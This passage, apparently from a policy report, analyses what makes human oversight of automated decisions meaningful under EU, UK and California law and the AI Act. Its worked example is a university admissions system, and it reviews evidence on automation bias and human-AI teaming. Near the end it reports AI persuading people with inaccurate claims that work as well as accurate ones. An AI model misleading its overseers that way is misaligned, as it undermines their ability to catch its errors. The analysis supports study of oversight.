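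Under Article 22, the effect on the applicant was significant, since refusing credit is one of the GDPR's own examples, and SCHUFA produced its scores automatically. The difficult question for the Court of Justice was whether a score is a "decision". According to Verfassungsblog (2023), it relied on the Wiesbaden court's factual finding that banks drew "strongly" on the score and that an insufficient one led to a refusal in almost all cases. The Court of Justice treated the score as the decision because it had in practice settled the matter before the bank acted.

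The court's second reason was to avoid a gap in protection. If only the bank's action counted as a decision, the applicant could have demanded an explanation from the bank, which didn't know how SCHUFA calculated the score. SCHUFA knew but would have had no duty to explain. Treating the score as a decision places the duty on the organisation that has the information.

Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* notes that the court also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle. It therefore protects people even if they have never heard of it and never object.

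The ruling makes token approval a much less reliable way around Article 22. In a document published by the Dutch senate (Eerste Kamer, 2025), the Dutch government reads the ruling as covering decisions that a person formally makes but that depend mainly on an earlier automated assessment. It concludes that human intervention has to be meaningful. That reading seems right even though the judgment dealt with a score that one company passed to another, because it would be strange if a university could avoid the rule by running the same software itself.

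"Strongly" is still a vague standard, since the court set no percentage. If officers who read each file before seeing the score agree with the software 95% of the time, the software may simply be good. If they see the score first, the same rate of agreement doesn't show whether they made a judgment. A university that wants to show that its officers decide would need evidence of how they work as well as how often they disagree.

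The European Commission has proposed changing Article 22 from a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions, in a bill separate from the one that delayed the AI Act. Under the proposal, an organisation could also treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it, as Addleshaw Goddard explains. The campaign group EDRi (2026) objects that this weakens the article as a structural safeguard and greatly expands organisations' discretion. National governments agreed their negotiating position in October 2026, but White reported in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that talks with the European Parliament were still ahead, so the existing text still applied in late October. Neither change would settle how much a person has to do before a decision stops being "solely" automated.

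### Three tests of meaningful involvement

In the United Kingdom, the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. This test has been in force since 5 February 2026, and anyone applying it must consider how far the decision depends on profiling. With Parliament's approval, the government can also make regulations declaring that particular kinds of involvement are or are not meaningful.

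The Act doesn't define "meaningful", so most of the detail comes from ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a draft from March. The ICO expects the reviewer to meet its criteria in every decision about a person, so spot checks aren't enough. The review has to happen before the decision takes effect, and the organisation should record it. Designing the system or typing in the data doesn't count as meaningful. The draft had not become final guidance by mid-November, when ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the ICO's guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

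The same Act contains a much weaker test for the intelligence services. The rule for everyone else depends on what the person actually does, but an intelligence service's decision is entirely automated only if the process gives no human "an opportunity" to accept, reject or influence it. A decision would therefore not count as entirely automated if an officer could have intervened but never did.

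The rules California's privacy regulator finished in 2025 cover technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making. The regulator narrowed this definition in May 2025 after broad criticism of an earlier draft. To fall outside the rules, a business must have a person who knows how to interpret and use the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision (quoted in Faegre Drinker, 2025). The rules apply mainly to private companies, so a public university would probably not have to follow them.

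| | EU | UK | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Status** | Article 22 in force; guidance not binding | Act in force; detailed criteria in draft | Rules final; duties start on 1 January 2027 |
| **What the reviewer must know** | Enough to go against the recommendation | The system's logic, outputs, limits and risks | How to interpret and use the output |
| **What the reviewer must consider** | All available data and additional factors | The data and factors behind the decision | The output and any other relevant information |
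| **Power** | Authority to depart from the recommendation | Discretion and authority to alter the decision | Authority to make or change the decision |
| **If involvement falls short** | Prohibited unless an exception applies | Mostly allowed, with safeguards | The business owes notices and other consumer rights |

The EU and British tests are similar, but the consequences of failing them differ more. An EU university whose reviewers do too little may have broken the law. A British university may usually automate the decision if it informs applicants and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. It therefore has less reason to pretend that somebody reviewed the file, but if it does automate the decision, a person gets involved only after a rejection, and only if the applicant asks. Stricter limits apply if the decision uses sensitive data, such as health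 information, which admissions essays often contain.

None of the three tests sets a minimum time. The Dutch regulator's July 2025 guidance comes closest to addressing this problem. Its concerns include manageable workloads, real authority and how often reviewers override the system, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. In testimony on openparliament.ca, a witness before a Canadian parliamentary committee used the word "quasi-automation" for processes in which somebody looks at each case for three to five seconds.

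### Two minutes per applicant

Suppose an officer at the university approves 240 rankings in an eight-hour day. With no breaks, that is two minutes each, far more than five seconds. The officer is also trained and can move any applicant up or down before the letters go out.

On paper, the officer meets most of the conditions. The review comes before the decision takes effect, the officer has authority to change the result, and a training course could cover the system's limits. The weak point in all three places is the material the officer has to consider. A full reading takes 15 minutes. At this pace, the officer can check the grades and skim the essay, but can hardly weigh the references against them. The officer could spend ten minutes on each of 24 difficult files, but that would leave just over a minute for each of the other 216. Under the ICO's draft, careful work on the 24 would not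 make the review of the 216 meaningful.

The workload also undermines the officer's authority. If moving an applicant requires a written justification that takes ten minutes, each disagreement takes as long as reviewing five other files. An officer with a target of 240 files will soon notice this, even if no manager discourages overrides.

An officer can't check an applicant's place in a ranking by reading only that applicant's file, however long they spend on it. They can see that the software misread a grade, and two minutes may be plenty to confirm that someone lacks a compulsory mathematics qualification. But whether the applicant deserves to be 4,990th or 5,010th depends on the other people near the cut-off.

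Under SCHUFA, a court would also consider how much the officer changed the software's rankings. If the officer changes two out of 240, the software has determined more than 99% of them, and the score looks very much like the decision. Forty well-explained changes would be stronger evidence that the officer decided, but still not conclusive. On the most likely facts, the two-minute review fails the EU and UK tests for any applicant whose case required judgment, and it would probably fail California's too if those rules applied.

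An officer who read every file in full would get through 32 a day. The university could reserve full readings for applicants near the cut-off, hide the score until the officer had formed a view, and compare those applicants with each other. For the rest, it would be more honest to treat the rejections as automated, check whether the law allows them, and give applicants a quick way to reach a person while places remain.

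## What a person needs in order to oversee a system

Giving an admissions officer 15 minutes per file instead of two would achieve little if the screen showed only a score out of 100, or if the head of admissions resented every change to the score. The EU's AI Act makes both the provider and the deployer of a high-risk system responsible for equipping its overseers. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively during use. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign suitable people to oversee the system and to support them. Both articles will apply to admissions systems from December 2027.

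### The five abilities in Article 14

The European Commission's *Article 14*, as amended in July 2026, lists five things that the provider must enable an overseer to do, as far as is "appropriate and proportionate". The provider can build measures for this into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. Article 14 gives little detail on what those measures should be. Spain's AI regulator suggests some in a non-binding guide (AESIA, 2025).

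An overseer must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits and monitor how it runs. The provider of the admissions tool might have to disclose that its training data included few applicants with foreign qualifications, and build a display that would reveal a sudden drop in their scores. The university would have to assign someone to watch that display. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) argues that monitoring works only if the right information is available and the overseer both notices it and interprets it correctly. The information could be unavailable if, for instance, the university kept nationalities in one database and scores in another. Even with a good display, people are bad at watching passively for long periods.

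Article 14 also covers automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. AESIA recommends that providers include a "forced error" mode, in which the system makes deliberate mistakes to test whether the deployer's staff catch them. The deployer should use it only for testing and training, since a planted mistake in live use could harm a real applicant. Without such a test, the duty is easy to satisfy on paper, because Article 14 requires only that overseers can "remain aware" of the bias, and a person can be aware of it and still approve a bad score. The problem gets worse when people have many outputs to review. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, cites a 404 Media report that several contractors who graded answers from OpenAI's models lost their jobs for using AI to do the grading.

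To interpret a score of 62, an officer has to know whether it is a predicted grade, a probability or a position relative to other applicants. AESIA suggests that providers explain outputs in language suited to each user and show what would have changed the result, such as "with a B in mathematics, this applicant would have scored 71". The university has to teach officers what the score measures and what it leaves out. But Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that Article 14's list of abilities does not mention the system's input. If the software misread a grade, an officer could interpret the score correctly and still wrongly reject the applicant.

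The power to disregard, override or reverse an output covers three actions. An officer disregards the score by judging the file without it, overrides it by moving the applicant up the ranking, and reverses it by withdrawing a rejection that has already gone out. The provider has to make these actions possible, and AESIA wants the system to record both its own proposal and the person's final action. The university has to give the officer the authority to act, and it needs places to offer if withdrawing a rejection is to have any effect. Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", which only seem to give a person influence. An example would be letting the officer move an applicant up a ranking that the program recalculates every night, returning the applicant to their old position.

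An overseer must also be able to intervene in the system's operation or halt it in a safe state, using a stop button or similar procedure. For the admissions tool, a safe state might mean no letters go out and officers can still open every file. Halting it halfway through the season would leave officers to read every remaining application by hand. AESIA therefore pairs immediate deactivation with a continuity plan. A university without spare readers would be under heavy pressure to keep a faulty system running, even though Article 26 requires deployers to suspend a system when they have reason to think it poses a serious enough risk.

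The Act requires more than one overseer for only one high-risk use, remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera against a database. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for police and border authorities.

### Competence, training, authority and support

Paragraph 2 of the European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The article doesn't define these words, and it leaves deployers free to organise their own staff and resources. For the university, competence would reasonably mean experience of reading applications, and training would mean practice on this system. Authority would mean that an officer's change stands, and support would include time,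 technical help and a manager who accepts disagreement.

Companies seem to read the EU AI Act's oversight requirement narrowly. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* reports that teams point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough. McClune complains that the Act requires a person who can override the system, while workplaces penalise that person. Neither source offers a survey, so it is unclear how common these failures are. But a chart shows only who holds the job, and an inspector would learn more from the overseer's daily workload and what happened to the last ten overrides.

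Deployers must also keep the system's automatic logs for a period suited to its purpose, and for at least six months. Six months could be too short for admissions. If the university deleted January's logs in July, it would no longer have that evidence when an applicant complained in September.

A broader duty on AI literacy has applied since February 2025. Article 4 covers everyone who operates or uses AI on an organisation's behalf, whether or not the system is high-risk. The original version required organisations to ensure a "sufficient level" of literacy, according to the European Commission's *AI talent, skills and literacy*. The Digital Omnibus, the July 2026 amendment, weakened this requirement. Under the new wording, quoted in Bundesnetzagentur's *AI literacy*, organisations must take measures to "support the development" of literacy, but they don't have to guarantee any particular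 level for any individual. Governments had wanted to make the duty voluntary. A&O Shearman's *Digital omnibus on AI* (2026) describes the compromise as a binding obligation of means, which requires organisations to make an effort but not to achieve a result.

Bundesnetzagentur, a German regulator, says Article 4 requires no certificate, standard course or AI officer. It still advises organisations to keep records, because a lack of literacy could count as a breach of their duty of care if somebody is harmed.

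The Omnibus did not change the stricter wording of Article 26(2). Suppose an officer attends a one-day course and still can't explain what the score predicts. Until December 2027, the university has only the weaker literacy duty, which it may have met. From then on, it would breach Article 26(2) by making that officer an overseer.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that a person can do this if and only if four conditions hold. **Causal power** means being able to make a real difference to the system or its effects. **Epistemic access** means knowing enough about the situation to recognise a risk and choose a remedy. **Self-control** means being able to decide on an action and carry it out. **Fitting intentions** means wanting to do the job properly.

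| Condition | What the officer needs | Nearest rules in the AI Act | What those rules omit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Changes that take effect | Override and stop; authority | Pressures that discourage using the power |
| Epistemic access | Knowledge of the system and the applicant | Understanding and interpretation; competence and training | The system's input |
| Self-control | Attention, and freedom to act on a judgment | Awareness of automation bias; override and stop | Fatigue and boredom |
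| Fitting intentions | A wish to prevent wrong rejections | Almost none | Motivation, prejudice and conflicting goals |

An overseer can meet three of the four conditions and fail completely on the fourth. Sterz and colleagues imagine a racist who oversees a university admissions system and deliberately overrides high rankings for people of colour. This person may be alert, well trained and fully authorised, but intends to discriminate. They illustrate the self-control condition with the job of watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles, which is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander.

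On this account, someone who meets the first three conditions is also morally responsible for the risk, so an effective overseer is a responsible person with fitting intentions. The triage nurse had full authority to overrule scores but lacked epistemic access, having no way of knowing that two teams had altered the system. The account therefore implies that the nurse isn't morally to blame for missing the fault, though the law may assign liability differently.

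Sterz and colleagues explain the missing fourth condition by noting that the Act regulates actions rather than motives. This is a sensible limit, because an inspector can't examine what an officer wants. But an employer influences motivation through things an inspector can examine, including quotas, bonuses and shift lengths. Regulators could treat these as part of the "necessary support" in Article 26(2) without changing the law.

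An overseer's good intentions can also conflict. A recruiter who has to invite the best candidates may also have to catch unfair scores, and the only way to correct an unfair score may be to invite someone who looks weaker on paper. Holding overseers accountable for their decisions can encourage them to pay attention, but requiring them to report only overrides may have the opposite effect.

The main weakness of the four conditions is that they require "sufficient" power or knowledge without saying how much is enough. Sterz and colleagues leave this open deliberately, because overseeing a factory robot requires different amounts than overseeing an admissions tool. A university could use the conditions to find out what its officers lack, but it would have to test how many errors they catch to learn whether they have enough power or knowledge.

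### What overseers do when the job is new to them

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) observed 12 students and researchers in computer science or psychology as they oversaw an AI model that graded test answers. All 12 had grading experience. In each of four workshops, a group of three had 20 minutes to check the model's grades for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds per answer.

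Most participants started grading everything again themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's. They found this inefficient and frustrating, and some felt useless, bored or tired. One participant said, "You still had to read everything, you still had to assess everything". Afterwards, the groups suggested checking only some answers, such as those with zero or full marks and those from students who had narrowly failed. They also discussed checking the easiest or most enjoyable answers, which would keep an overseer motivated but leave mistakes in the hard answers uncorrected.

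The participants wanted to know what their role was, how the AI reached its grades and where they could contribute meaningfully. They also wanted contact with other people doing the job. When they then designed screens on paper, several groups wanted to see how confident the AI was, so that they could start where they were most needed. Another idea was a "Board of Shame" for sharing odd answers with colleagues. One group gave the AI a human-like name and appearance, which Faas and colleagues warn may make people more biased towards its grades.

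Faas and colleagues combined these ideas with research on job design into 12 considerations, including variety, feedback, control over one's own methods and a tolerable workload. The study shows how experienced graders reacted to a rushed and unfamiliar task. It didn't test whether the new screens helped anyone find more errors, so the considerations are best treated as promising ideas. Sorting by confidence would also put a file at the bottom of the pile if the system confidently misread the transcript, so an overseer would need to check some randomly chosen files as well.

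One of the designs would be risky in admissions. To stop overseers from grading everything again, two groups left out the "accept" button for individual tests and kept only a button for finishing the whole task. This suits an overseer who monitors a system and corrects what stands out. But the system's decision stands by default on any file that nobody opens, so a rejection made this way would hardly count as a human decision. For high-risk uses, AESIA usually recommends that a person validate each action, even when there are many actions, because harm to someone's rights may be hard to reverse.

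### Oversight by more than one person

Gaube and colleagues separate the people who use a system from the people who oversee it, although one person can do both. They also divide oversight into three layers:

- **Real-time oversight** deals with single outputs, as when an officer corrects a score before the letter goes out.
- **Systemic oversight** looks at results over days or weeks and can lead to retraining or redesign.
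- **Compliance oversight** enforces legal and contractual duties.

People at different layers of oversight need to communicate. An officer who notices three misread transcripts from the same country should be able to alert someone who can check the rest.

Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template for documenting who monitors what and who can intervene, and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, writing down the roles revealed that two official overseers might each leave a problem to the other. Adding a second reviewer can therefore weaken oversight unless the organisation decides who must act. The four trials show that the template can expose a gap in a plan, but they don't measure whether it reduces harm. Gaube and colleagues also warn about productivity targets that reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly,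 which documentation won't fix if management keeps the targets.

### Standards in draft

Technical standards should eventually turn Article 14's general wording into requirements that a provider can test. The European draft on human oversight came out on 7 August 2026 and was open for public comment until 7 October, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). The draft is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. The contents DIN published cover how quickly an overseer must react, what to do about overload and how to test for automation bias, all of which Article 14 leaves vague or omits. The draft also has separate requirements for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output.

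Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), an overview from Luxembourg, listed the European oversight standard as under development in July, although the quality management standard had already been published. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC are developing their own guidance, ISO/IEC 42105, for all types of organisations. Comments on that draft closed in February 2026, according to DIN's *Information technology* (2025).

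A finished European standard would make compliance easier to show. However, Sterz and colleagues note that following such a standard creates only a presumption of compliance, and that courts would still have to decide whether the oversight was effective.

### Systems that take many steps

An officer can manage to interpret and override a system's output when it produces one score per applicant. An AI agent, which carries out a task by taking a series of actions itself, is much harder to oversee. Suppose the university's agent detects a missing transcript, emails the school, reads the reply, updates the file, recalculates the score and drafts a rejection. If the school sent the wrong student's grades, an officer who sees only the draft may not know.

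Small error rates add up over many steps. If an agent takes 20 steps per applicant and gets each one right 99% of the time, independently of the others, it completes all 20 correctly for only about 82% of applicants. Reviewing every step for 10,000 applicants would mean checking 200,000 actions, which would take about 556 hours at ten seconds each. Ten seconds is also too short to understand why the agent took a step. Some actions take effect before the officer sees any result, and an override can't recall an email that sent private information to the wrong school. Stopping the agent partway could leave half the files updated and the rest out of date.

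Gaube and colleagues add that several interacting models or agents can behave in ways that are hard to interpret, and that overseeing such systems in real time may be infeasible. The European draft standard has a clause on cases where real-time intervention is technically infeasible.

An officer doesn't always need to follow every step. Comparing the final record with the original transcript would catch a wrong grade wherever it entered the process. This works less well for omissions, such as a reference that the agent never requested. The university could require approval before the agent contacts anyone or changes a grade, prevent it from sending rejections, and have a specialist examine complete histories for a random sample of applicants. These limits would slow the agent, but they would focus human attention on the mistakes that are hardest to undo.

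### Equipping the admissions officer

The officer's screen should first show the original transcript, essay and references next to the data the software extracted from them. The officer records a provisional view before the score appears. Sterz and colleagues recommend considering this order because people who see a system's answer first tend to notice the information that fits it. The screen then shows the score, the main reasons for it, any warning about unusual qualifications, and the applicants ranked just above and below.

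The 500 applicants just below the cut-off get a full reading and the other 4,500 proposed rejections get five minutes each, which takes 500 hours in total. Officers send any of the 4,500 files that need judgment to a full reading. If one in ten does, the total is about 613 hours, roughly half the time needed to read all 5,000 in full. If half do, it is about 1,063 hours and most of the saving is lost. The university should budget for that possibility and let officers alternate reading with other work. At five hours of reading a day, ten officers would need about 12 working days for the 613 hours.

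An officer's change to a score stands unless the head of admissions reads the same file and gives a reason for disagreeing. Officers write one sentence whether they accept the score or change it, so accepting it is no quicker. Nobody has a daily quota. A separate person, who isn't responsible for filling the 2,000 places, compares results across groups every week and can suspend the system.

Before the season starts, the university runs the forced error test on 200 practice files, 20 of which contain planted mistakes. If the officers miss ten of the mistakes, the university has time to change the screen, the schedule or the software before real applications arrive.

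## Whether human review improves decisions

Suppose that in the forced error test the officers fix ten of the 20 planted mistakes but also wrongly change nine of the 180 correct results. Their review raises the number of correct files from 180 to only 181 out of 200. An office that counted only the ten fixes would overestimate how much the review helped.

### When a reviewer makes things better

The same arithmetic applies to any yes-or-no decision, such as whether to reject an applicant. Let *a* be the probability that the system is right, *c* the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and *w* the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overturns. A decision can end up right in two ways. Either the system is right and the reviewer leaves the result alone, which has probability a(1 − w), or the system is wrong and the reviewer corrects it, which has probability (1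 − a)c. Adding them gives:

joint accuracy = a(1 − w) + (1 − a)c

Without a reviewer, accuracy is simply a. The reviewer changes it by (1 − a)c − aw, so review helps only if:

(1 − a)c > aw

In other words, the reviewer has to fix more decisions than they spoil. The officers in the test have c = 0.5 and w = 0.05. Here is how they would do with systems of different quality:

| System's accuracy | Errors per 10,000 files | Errors fixed | Correct results spoiled | Accuracy after review |
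|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2,000 | 1,000 | 400 | 86% |
| 90% | 1,000 | 500 | 450 | 90.5% |
| 95% | 500 | 250 | 475 | 92.75% |
| 98% | 200 | 100 | 490 | 94.1% |

The officers are equally skilled in every row. They raise one system's accuracy from 0.90 to 0.905 but lower another's from 0.98 to 0.941, because the better system has fewer errors for them to fix and more correct results for them to wrongly overturn. They improve accuracy only when the system's own accuracy is below c/(c + w), or about 91%, where c is the share of errors they correct and w is the share of correct results they wrongly overturn. To break even with the 98% system, they could wrongly overturn only about 1% of its correct results.

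This makes the practice test easy to misread. The university planted mistakes in 10% of the files, so if the live system makes mistakes in only 2%, a small gain in the test becomes a loss of almost four percentage points in use. The university should take c and w from the test but estimate a from real files, for instance by having officers carefully re-read a random sample from last year.

A reviewer who is less accurate than the system can still help, but only by overriding it selectively. If an officer with 85% accuracy ignored the system and judged every file afresh, accuracy would fall from 90% to 85%. The officers in the test do better because they are ten times as likely to change a wrong result as a correct one.

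So far, wrongly rejecting an applicant and wrongly reversing a correct rejection have counted as equally bad, but the university may weigh them differently. Of 5,000 rejections proposed by the 98% system, 100 would be mistaken. The officers would reverse 50 of those, along with 245 correct rejections. Their review is worthwhile if rejecting a deserving applicant is at least five times as bad as reversing a correct rejection. When places are limited, though, an undeserved admission also takes a place from a stronger applicant. The university can reduce this harm by treating an override as a request for a full reading rather than as an admission. The 245 unnecessary readings would take about 61 hours, but nobody would lose a place if the second reader judged those applications correctly.

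### People and machines, alone and together

Until recently, the main evidence on how people and AI perform together came from a meta-analysis. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. On average, the combinations scored 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g) above people alone, but 0.23 below whichever of the two was better alone.

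How well people and AI performed together depended on the type of task. When people chose between fixed options, as an officer does in accepting or rejecting an applicant, the combination performed worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.27). It performed slightly better when they created something, such as a text or an image (g = 0.19), but that estimate was based on only 34 results and was not significantly different from zero.

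The outcome depended more on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people did, combining the two gave better results than either alone (g = 0.46). When the AI did, the combination performed worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One of the experiments showed both patterns with the same interface and pool of participants. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55% and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 81% and the two together 90%.

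Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesise that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves. This fits the accuracy condition, since it would mean a high c and a low w. It also suggests that reviewers help least where the system most outperforms them, which is where an organisation has the best reason to buy it.

Most of these experiments predate today's generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. The newest synthesis, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), is by the same team and covers only generative AI. The team used AI agents to find, read and code the studies. As of October 2026, the synthesis included 1,955 results from 420 papers. Again, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (g = −0.35).

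The second figure is less certain because only 171 of the results included a test of the AI alone. It shrinks to −0.20 when outlying experiments are excluded. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage of the AI agents' work. Still, two almost entirely separate sets of studies, using different kinds of AI, show the same pattern. Individual results in both sets varied too widely for either average to predict what will happen in a particular office.

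Splitting the work may be better than having a person check a finished answer. In the 2026 synthesis, people and AI did better together when they handled different parts of a task. The earlier meta-analysis included only three experiments in which the split was fixed in advance, and their average gain was not statistically significant. Neither finding shows that dividing the work caused the improvement. It would still make sense for the university to use software to extract grades and have officers judge the essays, instead of asking officers to check a total score.

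If the law, or a reason other than accuracy for having a human decide, rules out full automation, the university should compare its officers using the system with its officers working alone, and the evidence favours using the system. If the university could lawfully automate the decision and wants a reviewer only to catch errors, it should compare the system with a reviewer to the system alone, and the reviewer may well lower accuracy.

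### Too much reliance, and too little

Reviewers who rely too much on a system's outputs (automation bias) lower c. Those who rely too little on them (often called algorithm aversion) reject good outputs, which raises w.

Researchers who study automation bias distinguish errors of omission, when someone fails to act because the system gave no alert, from errors of commission, when someone follows wrong advice despite evidence against it. Green cites a study of a live facial recognition system in London, where police judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. In other experiments he reviews, people discounted accurate recommendations. People often both trusted wrong outputs and discounted accurate ones, because they were bad at telling them apart.

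An override rate alone is weak evidence of whether human review improves decisions. Suppose two officers each review 1,000 results from a system that is 90% accurate, and each changes 95 of them. The first corrects 50 errors and makes 45 correct results wrong, for a net gain of five correct results. The second corrects 20 errors and makes 75 correct results wrong, for a net loss of 55. A regulator who looked only at override rates would rate the two officers as equally independent.

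Explaining a system's outputs to reviewers can raise agreement without raising accuracy. If an explanation makes every output look more reasonable, reviewers will change fewer results, both wrong and right. Suppose the first officer now fixes 30 errors and wrongly changes 27 correct results. The officer accepts 943 results instead of 905, but the number of correct decisions falls from 905 to 903. A manager might conclude from the higher agreement that the officer understood the system better.

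Green reports studies with similar results. Explanations led people to trust recommendations more even when those were wrong, and in one study even when the explanations had nothing to do with how the algorithm worked. In the 2024 meta-analysis, explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI did together. The 2026 synthesis did find that people improved more over working alone when the AI gave explanations, but following a strong AI more often would produce the same improvement, even if people got no better at catching its errors.

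### What trials of countermeasures found

Green cites two studies in which people and algorithms produced better joint results when people were prompted to reach a preliminary decision before seeing the algorithm's suggestion. The admissions screen already works this way. The method takes time, because an officer has to read the file to form a view, and much of the system's purpose is to save that reading.

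In the research Green reviews, training reduced some aspects of automation bias but didn't eliminate it, and the bias persisted even after explicit instructions to verify the system's output. Some agencies already require a written justification or a supervisor's approval for overrides, and Green lists both as measures researchers should evaluate. Both might reduce careless overrides, but they could just as easily discourage good ones.

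Feedback on whether decisions turned out to be right may be more promising. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis. They found that the typical experiment gave participants one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were correct. Only ten of the 74 papers included such feedback.

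Human-AI combinations had an average effect size of g = 0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it, compared with the better of human or AI alone, though neither figure was clearly different from zero. The gap was wider when the AI also explained its answers, at 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. Explanations may help mainly when people can find out whether the AI's answer was right, and so learn which explanations to distrust.

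This is a good reason to doubt that reviewers can't improve, but it doesn't prove that feedback works. Only 24 results combined explanations with feedback, and none of the studies randomly assigned which participants got feedback. An article in The Parliament Magazine describes contrary evidence from an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation of the algorithm and several rounds of using it. In three studies with detailed data, Berger and colleagues found that people learned to follow a better-performing AI only when they had informative signals.

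Admissions officers get very poor feedback on their decisions because they wait years for admitted students' results and never get any for rejected applicants. Planted mistakes can provide some of the missing feedback, since the university knows the right answer and can tell the officer immediately. The university could repeat short practice sessions during the season instead of testing officers only once. This would teach officers to spot misread transcripts, but it would not show them whether they are right about an applicant's promise.

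### Whether overseers prevent discrimination

The EU relies on human oversight partly to protect fundamental rights, including the right not to suffer discrimination. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre on whether overseers provide that protection. The researchers recruited 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany.

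First, 528 members of the public acted as applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for work, and played a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. The researchers used the results to train two kinds of AI. The "generic" version used gender and nationality, and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The "fair" version left both out.

Each professional then chose between applicants in 12 pairs, with help from the generic AI, the fair AI or neither. Gaudeul and colleagues told those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and told those with the fair AI that relying on it would not. The professionals' pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had worked or how much they had repaid.

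The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic, discriminatory one. Without AI, they favoured women over men and Germans over Italians. With the fair AI, the gender gap disappeared but the bias by nationality remained. With the generic AI, they discriminated against women instead, and Italians fared worse too, even though the professionals had been warned and had full power to disagree.

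The professionals didn't follow either AI very closely, so automation bias is not the main explanation. Even when the AI rated one applicant clearly higher, they chose that person only about 55% of the time. The discriminatory AI still shifted their decisions. Their own preferences also influenced their choices, about equally with and without AI, so using the fair AI did not remove their biases.

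The experiment may exaggerate the problem, because following either AI would have earned most participants more than their own choices did. This gave those with the generic version a financial reason to accept its discrimination. But real recruiters and lenders face similar pressure. In interviews with 13 of the participants, people said they saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer advice on when to override the AI and feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

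The university should check the system for discrimination before officers use it, and check the officers' overrides afterwards. If officers move up 8% of the German applicants near the cut-off but only 4% of equally strong Italian ones, their review introduces a bias that an audit of the software alone would not find. The person who compares results across groups every week should therefore look at the rankings before and after officers change them.

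### What stronger AI changes

The July 2026 review *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* concludes that where AI is already better than people at decisions with checkable answers, human involvement has repeatedly made the decisions worse unless someone deliberately designed the collaboration. The number of such tasks is growing. Forecasting is a useful example because it needs judgement, has clear right answers and resembles predicting whether an applicant will finish a degree.

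On the forecasting platform Metaculus, a team of ten professional forecasters led a team of the ten best bots by about 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports that the lead had shrunk to 0.26 points by summer 2026, a statistical tie. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes a similar result on another benchmark, whose human forecasters have exceptional records.

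Most admissions officers are not elite forecasters, so a good enough system could plausibly predict degree completion better than they do. But a university can't assume that the system it bought is that good. The professional forecasters beat a team of all 274 bots by 12 points per question, and four of them ranked above every individual bot. A scoring tool trained on a few years of old applications may be much weaker than the best general models.

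People can still improve decisions when they are only as accurate as the system, as long as they make different mistakes. Berger and colleagues note that statistically combining independent human and AI judgements has a well-documented benefit. The officer and the system could each give a score without seeing the other's, and the university could average the two. The officer would then not have to judge when the system is wrong, which people do badly. But a formula would determine the final decision, so the university would find it harder to say that a person had made it.

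Errors from stronger AI can also be harder to resist. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with almost 19,000 conversations. AI moved people's views on British policy questions 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than elite debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the topics and spent hours preparing. In another experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral chat, professional canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and AI by 21.3 pence.

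The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it says. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and how much people thought their partner had made up was almost unrelated to how much of what it said was false.

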